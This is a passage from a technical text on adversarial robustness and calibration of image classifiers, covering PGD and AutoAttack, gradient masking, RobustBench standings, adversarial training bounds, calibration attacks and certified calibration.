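The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. The maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by about 3% of the range. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

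The size of a perturbation budget means little unless the norm is stated. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 1.74. A Euclidean budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a shift of only 2.3/255 per value.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual convention, in which researchers choose perturbation budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same and assume that the attacker knows the network completely. The paper treats resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

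### Searching for a failure

Computing adversarial error exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of the NLL with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the true class less probable. For the maximum norm, the repeated step, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives it for a close relative of PGD, is

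$$x^{(t+1)} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Bigl(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \text{NLL}(x^{(t)}, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Each colour value moves by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The clipping then brings any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit. PGD usually starts at a random point within the limit. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

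The attack's result depends on its step size. Steps that are too long jump over the region where the classifier fails, and steps that are too short may not reach it before the attack ends. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* mostly used steps of $0.15\varepsilon$. Automatic PGD (APGD) removes this choice by starting with long steps and shortening them when the loss stops rising.

In the guide to the *RobustBench* software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attack one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on 50 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The model classifies 46 of the images correctly before any attack, 29 under ordinary PGD and 27 under APGD. A second version of APGD, which maximizes a different loss, makes the model misclassify one of those 27. The measured adversarial error therefore rises from 42% to 46% to 48% on the same model and images.

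AutoAttack extends this to a fixed set of four attacks:

- APGD that raises the NLL.
- APGD that raises the difference of logits ratio, a loss based on the gap between the true class and its rivals. This version aims at particular wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
- Square Attack, which tries out changes and observes the outputs without using gradients.

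AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds. An attack that works badly on a particular network therefore has little effect on the measured error if another works well. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks, which together meet much of a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues for sound evaluation.

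### Why the measured value is a lower bound

Every failure that an attack finds is real, but the attack may miss alterations that would cause other images to be misclassified. The measured adversarial error is therefore at most the true adversarial error on the same test images.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much attack effort affects measured robustness. To save computing time, it omits FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and attacks only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. This difference is small compared with most gaps between defences, but large enough to change the ranking of defences with similar scores.

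The lower bound holds only if the attack stays within its budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors* (2025) examines an attack that had apparently reduced a defence's accuracy to almost zero at 8/255. An error in the attack code let changes grow far beyond this limit, to about 83/255 in one example. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which presents a framework for testing attacks, warns against trusting off-the-shelf attack code without validating it.

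Certification gives an upper bound on adversarial error, whereas attacks give a lower bound. A certified method proves, for some images, that no change within the budget can alter a correct decision, and the upper bound is the share of images without such a proof. For one small CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, the proofs cover 32.24% of the images and AutoAttack leaves 32.64% correctly classified, so the true adversarial error lies between 67.36% and 67.76%. Such close agreement is unusual. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often underestimate robustness considerably, especially for networks not trained for certification.

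### How hidden gradients make a defence look robust

PGD needs a useful gradient. Suppose a classifier first rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. PGD stays where it started, so the measured adversarial error equals the ordinary classification error. But a slightly larger change pushes some values over a rounding threshold, and the classifier may be as easy to fool as it would be without the rounding.

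Very confident outputs can cause the same problem. The gradient of the NLL with respect to each logit is the predicted probability of that class, with 1 subtracted for the true class. If the true class's logit is 200 above the others, their probabilities are around $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the computed gradient vanishes. Multiplying all logits by a large positive number can therefore lower the measured adversarial error, even though the predictions and the true adversarial error stay the same. AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss prevents this because rescaling the logits does not change its value.

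A gradient-free attack provides a further check for hidden gradients. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found no failures that APGD had missed on its CIFAR-10 models, which is consistent with gradients that work properly. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that hidden gradients are unlikely to have inflated an AutoAttack result because AutoAttack uses a variety of attacks.

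The RobustBench leaderboard contains some exceptions. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It raised the leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. When evaluators reran APGD using a smooth substitute for the added operation to compute gradients, the figure fell to 73.10%, below the original model's. Another defence's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators attacked it with images made to fool the network it was built on. For a third defence, adding many restarts of Square Attack lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

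To limit the problem, RobustBench excludes classifiers that have gradients that are generally zero, contain random elements, or run an optimisation for each image. Croce and colleagues found that such designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

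### Adversarial error as a function of the budget

Each image has a smallest perturbation budget at which the classifier fails on it, and this is zero if the classifier is already wrong. Adversarial error at $\varepsilon$ is the share of images whose smallest budget is at most $\varepsilon$. It therefore equals the classification error at $\varepsilon = 0$ and never falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. For an ordinary model, it rises quickly towards one.

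The following table shows invented curves for two ordinarily trained models, A and B, and an adversarially trained model, C.

| Maximum-norm budget | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 22% | 30% |
| 0.1/255 | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| 1/255 | 75% | 62% | 34% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 68% |

At a budget of 0.1/255, the models rank as they do on clean images, so the attack adds almost no information beyond clean classification error. At 4/255, the attack no longer distinguishes A from B. B resists small changes better than A, but this difference appears only at the intermediate budget.

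Real models behave similarly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse et al.) reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below an accuracy of 0.1. It uses a combination of FGSM and PGD instead. These weaker attacks give a looser lower bound on adversarial error but leave more variation between ordinary models. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* tests each model at perturbation sizes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which shows how quickly it deteriorates.

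No classifier can do well at very large budgets. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that image a single label, which is right for only one class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this limits robust accuracy to about 11%. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, called a published claim of more than 60% at this budget impossible.

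The choice between absolute and relative adversarial accuracy can also reverse a ranking. Absolute adversarial accuracy is the robust accuracy. Relative adversarial accuracy, used in the earlier table of five ImageNet models, is the robust accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. On the leaderboard, a well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, a relative score of 0.51. The small certified network has 44.73% and 32.64%, a relative score of 0.73. The 2018 network classifies more images correctly under attack, but the certified network keeps a larger share of its much lower clean accuracy.

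Relative accuracy reduces the influence of clean accuracy, which helps when studying robustness separately. But a useless classifier can also score well on it. A program that always answers "dog" has a perfect relative score at every budget. The absolute score is the relevant measure for someone who needs correct answers under attack.

### Adversarial training and the worst-case NLL

Adversarial training lowers the NLL on the most damaging version of each training image within the budget, instead of on the image as it is. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with formulating this as a min-max problem:

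$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} -\ln p_y(x+\delta;\theta)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. For each batch, PGD first searches for changes to the images that raise the NLL, and the training algorithm then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the NLL on the altered images. This takes a lot of computation, because ten steps of PGD require ten extra gradient computations for every update.

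The quantity inside the expectation is the worst-case NLL of an image. Its average limits adversarial error, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If the classifier gets $x+\delta$ wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the true class. The two probabilities add up to at most one, so $p_y(x+\delta) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the worst-case NLL of the image is at least $\ln 2$.
2. Every image that counts towards adversarial error therefore contributes at least $\ln 2$ to the sum of worst-case NLLs, and no image contributes less than zero. Averaging gives

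$$\text{AE}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\text{worst-case NLL}}{\ln 2}$$

By the same argument, when the perturbation budget is zero, classification error is at most the ordinary NLL divided by $\ln 2$ (about 0.693).

The next table shows how loose the bound is in four invented cases. For simplicity, all failing images in a case share one true-class probability under the worst change, and all surviving images share another.

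| Adversarial error | True-class probability, failing images | True-class probability, surviving images | Worst-case NLL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.069 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.160 | 23% |
| 40% | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.412 | 204% |
| 0% | – | 0.40 | 0.916 | 132% |

The bound is exact only if the correct class has probability 0.5 on every misclassified image and 1 on all others. Once the worst-case NLL exceeds 0.693, the bound is above 100% and rules out no error rate. This happens even in the last case, where the attacker never succeeds because 0.40 is still the highest probability among many classes.

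Temperature scaling can tighten the bound because it changes the worst-case NLL but not adversarial error. The cat and dog classifier from the previous section misclassifies 10% of clean images. Its NLL gives a bound of 68% at a confidence of 0.99 and 47% at the calibrated confidence of 0.90.

In practice, researchers do not know the true worst-case NLL. PGD may miss the most damaging change, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the maximum. Dividing that loss by $\ln 2$ does not give a guaranteed upper bound on adversarial error, so a low loss during adversarial training does not prove that adversarial error is low.

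The inequality is safer to use in the other direction, to bound NLL from adversarial error. If an attack finds failures on 26% of the images, the true worst-case NLL averaged over all the images must be at least $0.26 \times 0.693 = 0.18$. The error rate gives no upper limit, because a few confident mistakes can dominate the worst-case NLL, as they can the clean NLL.

### Why a low NLL on clean images is not enough

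The worst-case NLL is at least as high as the clean NLL, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. A low worst-case NLL therefore implies a low clean NLL, but the reverse does not hold, because the clean NLL does not depend on how fast the outputs change as the image changes.

A linear classifier with two classes shows how large the difference can be. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. Suppose the classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get the gap between the two logits. If the gap is 10 in favour of the true class, that class receives a probability of 0.99995 and the NLL is about 0.00005.

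An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can shift every value in the direction that lowers the gap. Each shift changes the gap by only 0.00016, but together they lower it by 23.6, to −13.6, ignoring values that are already at their limits. The classifier then chooses the wrong class, and the NLL is 13.6. Shifts of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and change the gap by about 0.06, so random noise of this size would not reveal the weakness.

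Small coordinated changes affect real networks much as they affect linear models, even though real networks are not linear. The standard CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, trained without attacked images, correctly classifies 94.78% of clean images and 0.0% under attack at 8/255.

### The RobustBench standings and their critics

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy known for each. The table shows the top models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard as of 2 April 2026 and in the RobustBench software's ImageNet list as of 22 May 2026, with an ordinary model for comparison. Both lists use the maximum norm.

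| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 26.29% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | 40.32% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% | 100% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model, from a 2024 paper, was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its adversarial error is less than half that of the 2018 network, which was 55.96%. The ImageNet figures use half the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show how much harder ImageNet is at the same budget.

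In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) criticises RobustBench for leaving out the loss of clean accuracy. He compared 186 of its robust models with ordinary models. On average, the robust models were 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. Part of this gap arises because the best ordinary models use stronger designs. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points. For ImageNet, where he found an exact match for every design, it was 8.5 points.

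RobustBench lists only one ordinary model each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is a poor baseline for many designs. In the table above, the robust Swin-L has a higher clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, a much weaker design. Bunzel's comparison also has weaknesses, since about half of his matches use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, and his reference accuracies come from papers with different training methods. He also ranks models by AutoAttack score, which puts MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10 even though the later attack lowered its result.

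Bunzel also points out that RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024 and its datasets have not changed for years. The standings therefore show the best models submitted and evaluated, which may not be the best that exist in 2026.

Other objections concern the attack. Hesse and colleagues cite earlier findings that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. A single norm also covers only one kind of attacker. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case across the attacks, robustness fell below random guessing.

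## Whether calibrated models resist attack, and the reverse

By definition, a classifier can be well calibrated or resistant to attack without being both. Experiments have still found links between the two properties, some by comparing images within one network and others by comparing different networks.

### Neither property guarantees the other

Temperature scaling, like doubling the logits, changes ECE and NLL but not the predicted classes, so the true adversarial error stays the same at every perturbation budget. An extreme temperature can still change the measured adversarial error by disturbing the gradients the attack uses.

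The same reasoning applies when the reported confidence is the same for every image. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and none under attack. Suppose a program keeps this network's decisions but reports a confidence of 0.9478 for every image. The ECE on clean images is then 0, while the adversarial error is still 100%. If the program reports 0.60 instead, the ECE is 0.348. The leading robust network has a measured adversarial error of 26.29%. Its ECE would be 0 if the program reported the network's clean accuracy as the confidence, and 0.337 if it reported 0.60.

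A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and make decisions that no attack can change, yet still be useless. Suppose a ten-class model assigns every class a probability of 0.1 for every image and breaks the tie by always choosing the first class. On a test set with equally many images of each class, its accuracy is 10%, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is 0. Its classification error is 90%. Its adversarial error is also 90% at every budget, because adversarial error includes ordinary mistakes. Its NLL is $\ln 10 = 2.303$.

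None of this rules out a statistical link among the networks that people actually train.

### Fragile images within one network

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a link between calibration and adversarial robustness by comparing images. An image lies close to the decision boundary if a small change to it would alter the predicted class. A classifier should be unsure about such images, but many networks are overconfident, so Qin and colleagues expected calibration to be worst on them.

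They used a 29-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and a 101-layer residual network on ImageNet. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on every test image to search for the smallest change, in the Euclidean norm, that alters the prediction. They then sorted the images by the size of this change into ten equal groups and computed accuracy, mean confidence and ECE for each.

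Qin and colleagues measured how far each image is from a change of prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. This distance differs from the smallest perturbation budget at which an image counts toward adversarial error, which is zero for every image the classifier already gets wrong. Sorting by that budget would put all the mistakes in the lowest groups and make those groups look miscalibrated by construction.

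Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance from the decision boundary, and confidence exceeded accuracy in every group on all three datasets. The gap was generally largest for the least robust images, and the ECE of the most robust was close to 0. ImageNet was a partial exception, because the model was relatively well calibrated on its least robust images. Qin and colleagues suggested that the larger training set had reduced overfitting, but did not test this.

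Some of the pattern may come from sampling error in ECE. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each group has 1,000. A perfectly calibrated group with confidences spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1 would have an expected ECE of about 0.02 from sampling error alone, while one with a confidence of 0.999 on every image would have an expected ECE below 0.001. Fragile groups therefore start with a higher ECE even without miscalibration. This bias cannot explain why confidence was above accuracy in all the groups, since sampling error would put it above accuracy in some groups and below in others.

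It is also unclear how much information the distance adds beyond the confidence. In a linear classifier with two classes, the distance to the boundary is the gap between the logits divided by a constant, so sorting by distance or by confidence gives the same order. The ten groups would then form a reliability diagram with equal-sized bins. In a deep network the two orders can differ, because the logits change faster with the pixels near some images than near others.

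### Using fragility to improve calibration

Qin and colleagues turned their finding into a training method based on label smoothing. Ordinary label smoothing softens the targets of all training images equally. Their version sorts the training images into ten groups by distance to the boundary and gives each group its own target. After every pass through the data, it updates the target $t_r$ of group $r$ from the matching group of validation images:

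$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \alpha\,\bigl(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r\bigr)$$

For example, if the validation group has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 lowers the target from 1 to 0.99. The network then learns to be less confident about images of that kind. Grouping images by confidence would not work, because a network's confidence is close to 1 on nearly all its training images.

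The table shows ECE on clean test images, in per cent. All the methods used the same wide residual network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 1.69 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 |
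| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 2.37 | 7.95 |

The one-group and ten-group versions differ only in whether they use the distance to the boundary. Grouping halved the ECE on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the gain was about as large as the variation between training runs, and it disappeared when Qin and colleagues saved time by computing the distances once on an ordinary network. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, did better on CIFAR-100 without any information about attacks.

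The grouping helped more on corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10, with the 29-layer network, mean ECE was 16.7% after ordinary training, 9.6% with one group and 6.4% with ten. On ImageNet-C the figures were 10.7%, 8.0% and 6.9%. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 6.5% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 4.2% on ImageNet-C.

These results support using fragility as a guide to where confidence needs correcting. They are not evidence that the resulting networks resist attack, because the method trains only on clean images. The method in the last row of the table does train on attacked images, and also teaches the network to be less confident about them. On clean images, its ECE was close to that of ordinary training for CIFAR-10 and higher for CIFAR-100.

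### Overconfidence and calibration error across networks

Even if fragile images are the worst calibrated in every network, a network with fewer of them can have a higher ECE. Suppose half of network A's images are fragile and have a calibration gap of 0.10, while the rest have no gap. Its ECE is 0.05. In network B, only a fifth of the images are fragile, but they have a gap of 0.20 and the rest have a gap of 0.05, so its ECE is 0.08.

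Comparisons between networks have led to claims that adversarial training makes networks less overconfident and that it lowers their calibration error. The evidence for reduced overconfidence is much better.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, collected 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard for maximum-norm attacks. For the CIFAR datasets, they trained each network design again without attacked images or extra data, to pair each robust network with an ordinary one. On clean images, the robust networks were generally less confident than the ordinary ones, whether they were right or wrong.

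The paper defines overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and underconfidence as one minus the mean confidence on right ones. By this definition, a perfectly calibrated classifier can be highly overconfident. The cat and dog classifier with 0.90 accuracy and confidence has an overconfidence of 0.90, because its confidence is also 0.90 when it is wrong. Lowering every confidence to 0.70 reduces its overconfidence to 0.70 but raises its ECE from 0 to 0.20. A network can therefore become less overconfident by the paper's definition by becoming underconfident in the ordinary sense, with a confidence below its accuracy.

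Croce and colleagues found that most of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in their collection were underconfident. They measured ECE on clean images and fitted the temperature that minimised it. For most of the networks trained against maximum-norm attacks, the best temperature was below 1, which is a sign of underconfidence. The average ECE of the robust networks was 21%, compared with 4% for the ordinary network. Only the ordinary network and one robust network were overconfident.

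The worst-calibrated robust network, by Pang and colleagues, had an ECE of 70%. Its clean accuracy is about 85%, so if it is underconfident throughout, its average confidence is only about 15%, compared with 10% for a uniform guess among ten classes. Its design probably matters more than its training. Grabinski and colleagues examined what appears to be the same network, which normalises its internal features and final weights, and found that a version trained without attacks was also unusually unconfident.

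Adversarial training itself may also lower confidence. The network learns its probabilities from attacked images, which it often gets wrong. Because it resists small changes, it should give similar probabilities for the clean originals. If it is right on 55% of attacked images and 85% of clean ones, an average confidence of 55% would match its accuracy on the attacked images but be too low for the clean ones.

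Temperature scaling greatly reduced, but did not remove, the difference in ECE between robust and ordinary networks. Much of the difference was therefore an error in the scale of the logits, which has no effect on adversarial error. The results also depended on the attack norm. Some networks trained against Euclidean attacks had a lower ECE than the ordinary network before scaling, but not after.

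Grabinski and colleagues report a lower mean ECE on clean images for robust CIFAR-10 networks (0.19) than for ordinary ones (0.67). The value of 0.67 cannot be right for ECE as normally defined. Most of the ordinary networks have high confidence and an accuracy of about 95%, and a network with that accuracy and a confidence of 1 on every image has an ECE of only 0.05. Croce and colleagues measured 0.04 for ordinary networks, which conflicts with the 0.67, and 0.21 for robust ones, which is close to the 0.19.

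On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues again found a lower ECE for the robust networks, but they had only five and warned against generalising. They also concluded that robust networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean images. Hesse and colleagues later found no correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error across 326 ImageNet models.

The robust networks' low confidence did not make their mistakes easier to recognise on clean images. Grabinski and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake. An ordinary wide residual network had an AUC of 0.933, and two robust networks of the same design had AUCs of 0.885 and 0.897. The robust networks had a clear advantage only under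 projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, where the ordinary networks were often more confident in their mistakes than in their correct answers.

### Calibration error on attacked images

Researchers can also compute ECE on the attacked images. The result depends heavily on the network's accuracy under attack. If the attack succeeds on every image, accuracy is 0 in every bin and ECE equals the average confidence. A network with 5% accuracy and a confidence of 0.10 on every image would have an ECE of only 0.05. Grabinski and colleagues consider ECE hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%.

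*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy, confidence and ECE for an adversarially trained 18-layer network with and without the proposed A3 module, which weakens some of the network's internal signals. The paper gives mean confidence separately for right and wrong predictions, and weighting the two by accuracy gives the overall mean. The calculation below assumes that the accuracy and confidence figures describe the same CIFAR-10 networks, as they appear to.

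| Network and images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3, clean | 0.850 | 0.792 | −0.058 | 0.072 |
| Without A3, 100-step PGD | 0.475 | 0.718 | +0.243 | 0.200 |
| With A3, clean | 0.844 | 0.658 | −0.186 | 0.069 |
| With A3, 100-step PGD | 0.570 | 0.535 | −0.035 | 0.140 |

The network without A3 is underconfident on clean images and strongly overconfident under attack. Its accuracy falls by 0.375 when PGD alters the images, but its confidence falls by only 0.074. A temperature that corrects its underconfidence on clean images would also raise its confidence on attacked images, making it even more overconfident there.

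The reported ECE values are less reliable. ECE cannot be smaller than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which is its value with a single bin, because splitting bins never lowers it. Two of the four reported values are below this minimum. The accuracy and confidence figures imply that A3 worsens calibration on clean images, from an ECE of at least 0.058 to at least 0.186, although Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that it improves calibration in every condition they tested. Under PGD, A3 brings mean confidence much closer to accuracy, mostly by making the network less confident everywhere.

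Attacks can also make a classifier more certain. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs, on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets. CLIP was often less uncertain about attacked images than about the clean originals, even with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Low confidence would therefore not alert a user to these mistakes.

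Lu and colleagues' remedy is adversarial training with an added penalty for differences between CLIP's outputs on clean and attacked images. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so comparing only those probabilities misses changes in the logits' overall size. The penalty therefore compares quantities that also depend on this size, which they interpret as the amount of evidence behind a prediction.

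Averaged over 16 datasets, ordinary CLIP had an accuracy of 64.45% on clean images and 0.51% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Their version had 54.17% and 30.58%. The closest competitor under attack had 30.52%, but its clean accuracy was only 49.91%. In a further test at 2/255, their version had the highest accuracy under attack and a lower ECE than the other adversarially tuned versions of CLIP.

This is better evidence for a joint improvement than low confidence alone, because accuracy under attack rose too. However, average accuracy was well below 50% even at the smaller budget, which makes ECE hard to interpret, and the evaluation ran only the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. The method also softens CLIP's probabilities by changing their temperature, so part of a difference in ECE may come from this rescaling unless every competing model receives its own best temperature.

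### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker may want to make a classifier's confidence misleading without changing the predicted class. Galil and El-Yaniv described attacks of this kind in 2021, and Obadinma and colleagues later studied them as calibration attacks. The general procedure resembles PGD, but the attacker tries to raise or lower the confidence and rejects any step that would change the predicted class.

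The most damaging combination is lower confidence in correct predictions and higher confidence in mistakes. The calibrated cat and dog classifier is right on 90 of 100 images, with 0.90 confidence on each. An attacker could, for example, lower the confidence to 0.55 on the 90 correct images and raise it to 0.99 on the 10 mistakes.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 10% | 10% |
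| ECE | 0 | 0.504 |
| NLL | 0.325 | 0.999 |

If a hospital used such a classifier and referred every case with confidence below 0.7 to a doctor, under the attack the doctor would see all the correct decisions and none of the mistakes.

Adversarial error does not measure how far an attacker can lower the model's confidence in predictions that stay correct. A correct prediction counts the same whether the attacker can lower its confidence to 0.89 or 0.51. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and no change within the attack budget can flip any of those 90 decisions, its adversarial error is 10%, whether or not the attacker can change its confidence.

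Confidence can fall sharply under perturbations too small to change the decision. The linear classifier from the previous section made a mistake at a budget of 4/255. Coordinated shifts of 1.6/255 leave its decision unchanged but lower its confidence from 0.99995 to about 0.64.

The worst-case NLL reflects such changes in confidence. Lowering the probability of the true class makes a correct prediction less confident, and on a mistake it usually moves probability towards the wrong class. Adversarial training that lowers the worst-case NLL can therefore limit some attacks on confidence as well as attacks on decisions, whereas a low adversarial error alone does not protect against attacks on confidence.

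### What certified calibration bounds

Robustness certificates cover a classifier's decisions but not its confidence. Emde and colleagues proposed certified calibration, which bounds how badly calibrated a classifier can become under any allowed change to its input. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medical images and computes a separate bound for each confidence bin.

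The difficult step is to limit how far the confidence can move. CalCErt measures how steeply the confidence responds to the pixels around each image. If the largest slope in bin $k$ is $L_k$ and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of $R$, the confidence should move by at most $L_k R$. The method leaves out images so close to the edge of a bin that they might leave it. For the remaining images, the bound on the gap between accuracy and confidence is

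$$\text{gap under attack} \;\le\; \text{gap on clean images} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m_k}} \;+\; L_k R$$

where $m_k$ is the number of images and the square root allows for sampling error in the accuracy. With 200 images, a clean gap of 0.05, a slope of 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.096 + 0.05 = 0.196.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the bounds on 11 medical datasets with an attack budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10. Between 90% and 99% of the bins stayed within their bounds, depending on the network and the attack, when the test images came from the same source as the calibration images. The share fell when the sources differed. The comparison methods covered roughly 30% to 50% of the bins, but they used the gap measured on attacked calibration images as the bound and added no margin, so a new sample would often exceed it by chance.

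The bounds were also loose. For two of the vision transformers they tested, the bound was on average 0.32 to 0.50 away from the measured gap, which cannot exceed 1.

The bins that fell outside their bounds matter more, because a proven bound should hold whenever the attacker stays within the budget. Sampling error can explain some of these failures, but the method also relies on the slope at the original image staying the same throughout the allowed region. A classifier that rounds its inputs, like the one that defeated PGD in the previous section, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the method would wrongly imply that an attack cannot change the classifier's confidence.

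The treatment of accuracy also has a gap. For a decision to change, two classes must tie at some point, and neither can then have a probability above 0.5. An image that stays in a bin above 0.5 therefore keeps its predicted class, provided the slope estimate holds. In lower bins, an attacker can change the decision while barely changing the confidence, and the sampling term does not cover the resulting mistakes.

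## What distribution shift does to the three scores

Classification error almost always rises when the test images come from a different distribution than the training images. ECE may not rise, because it depends on whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. NLL usually rises, since its refinement term grows as the classes become harder to separate. Adversarial error cannot be lower than classification error on the same images, so a shift that raises classification error also raises the minimum for adversarial error.

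### Calibration fitted on familiar images

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted on undistorted images still corrects a network's confidence under distribution shift. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways at five intensities each. For comparison, they tested an ensemble of ten networks and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and averages the resulting predictions.

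The table gives their ImageNet results across the distorted versions of the test set.

| Method | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE | Median NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 2.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 2.837 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 3.046 |
| Ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 | 2.446 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but its ECE rose as the distortions grew stronger, and the ensemble did much better. A single temperature is fitted to match confidence to accuracy on clean images, and it stays fixed when the images shift. If the network remains nearly as confident on distorted images that it now gets wrong, the fitted temperature is too low for them.

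Dropout had less than half the ordinary network's median ECE but a higher median NLL. A method can therefore look better calibrated on distorted images and still give worse probabilities overall. The ensemble improved both scores and was also the most accurate method. Size alone does not explain these gains, because networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or strong distortion.

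Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on ID data does not usually carry over to shifted data. They compared ways of training and correcting a given architecture, but a comparison between architectures two years later had more encouraging results.

### Newer architectures hold their calibration longer

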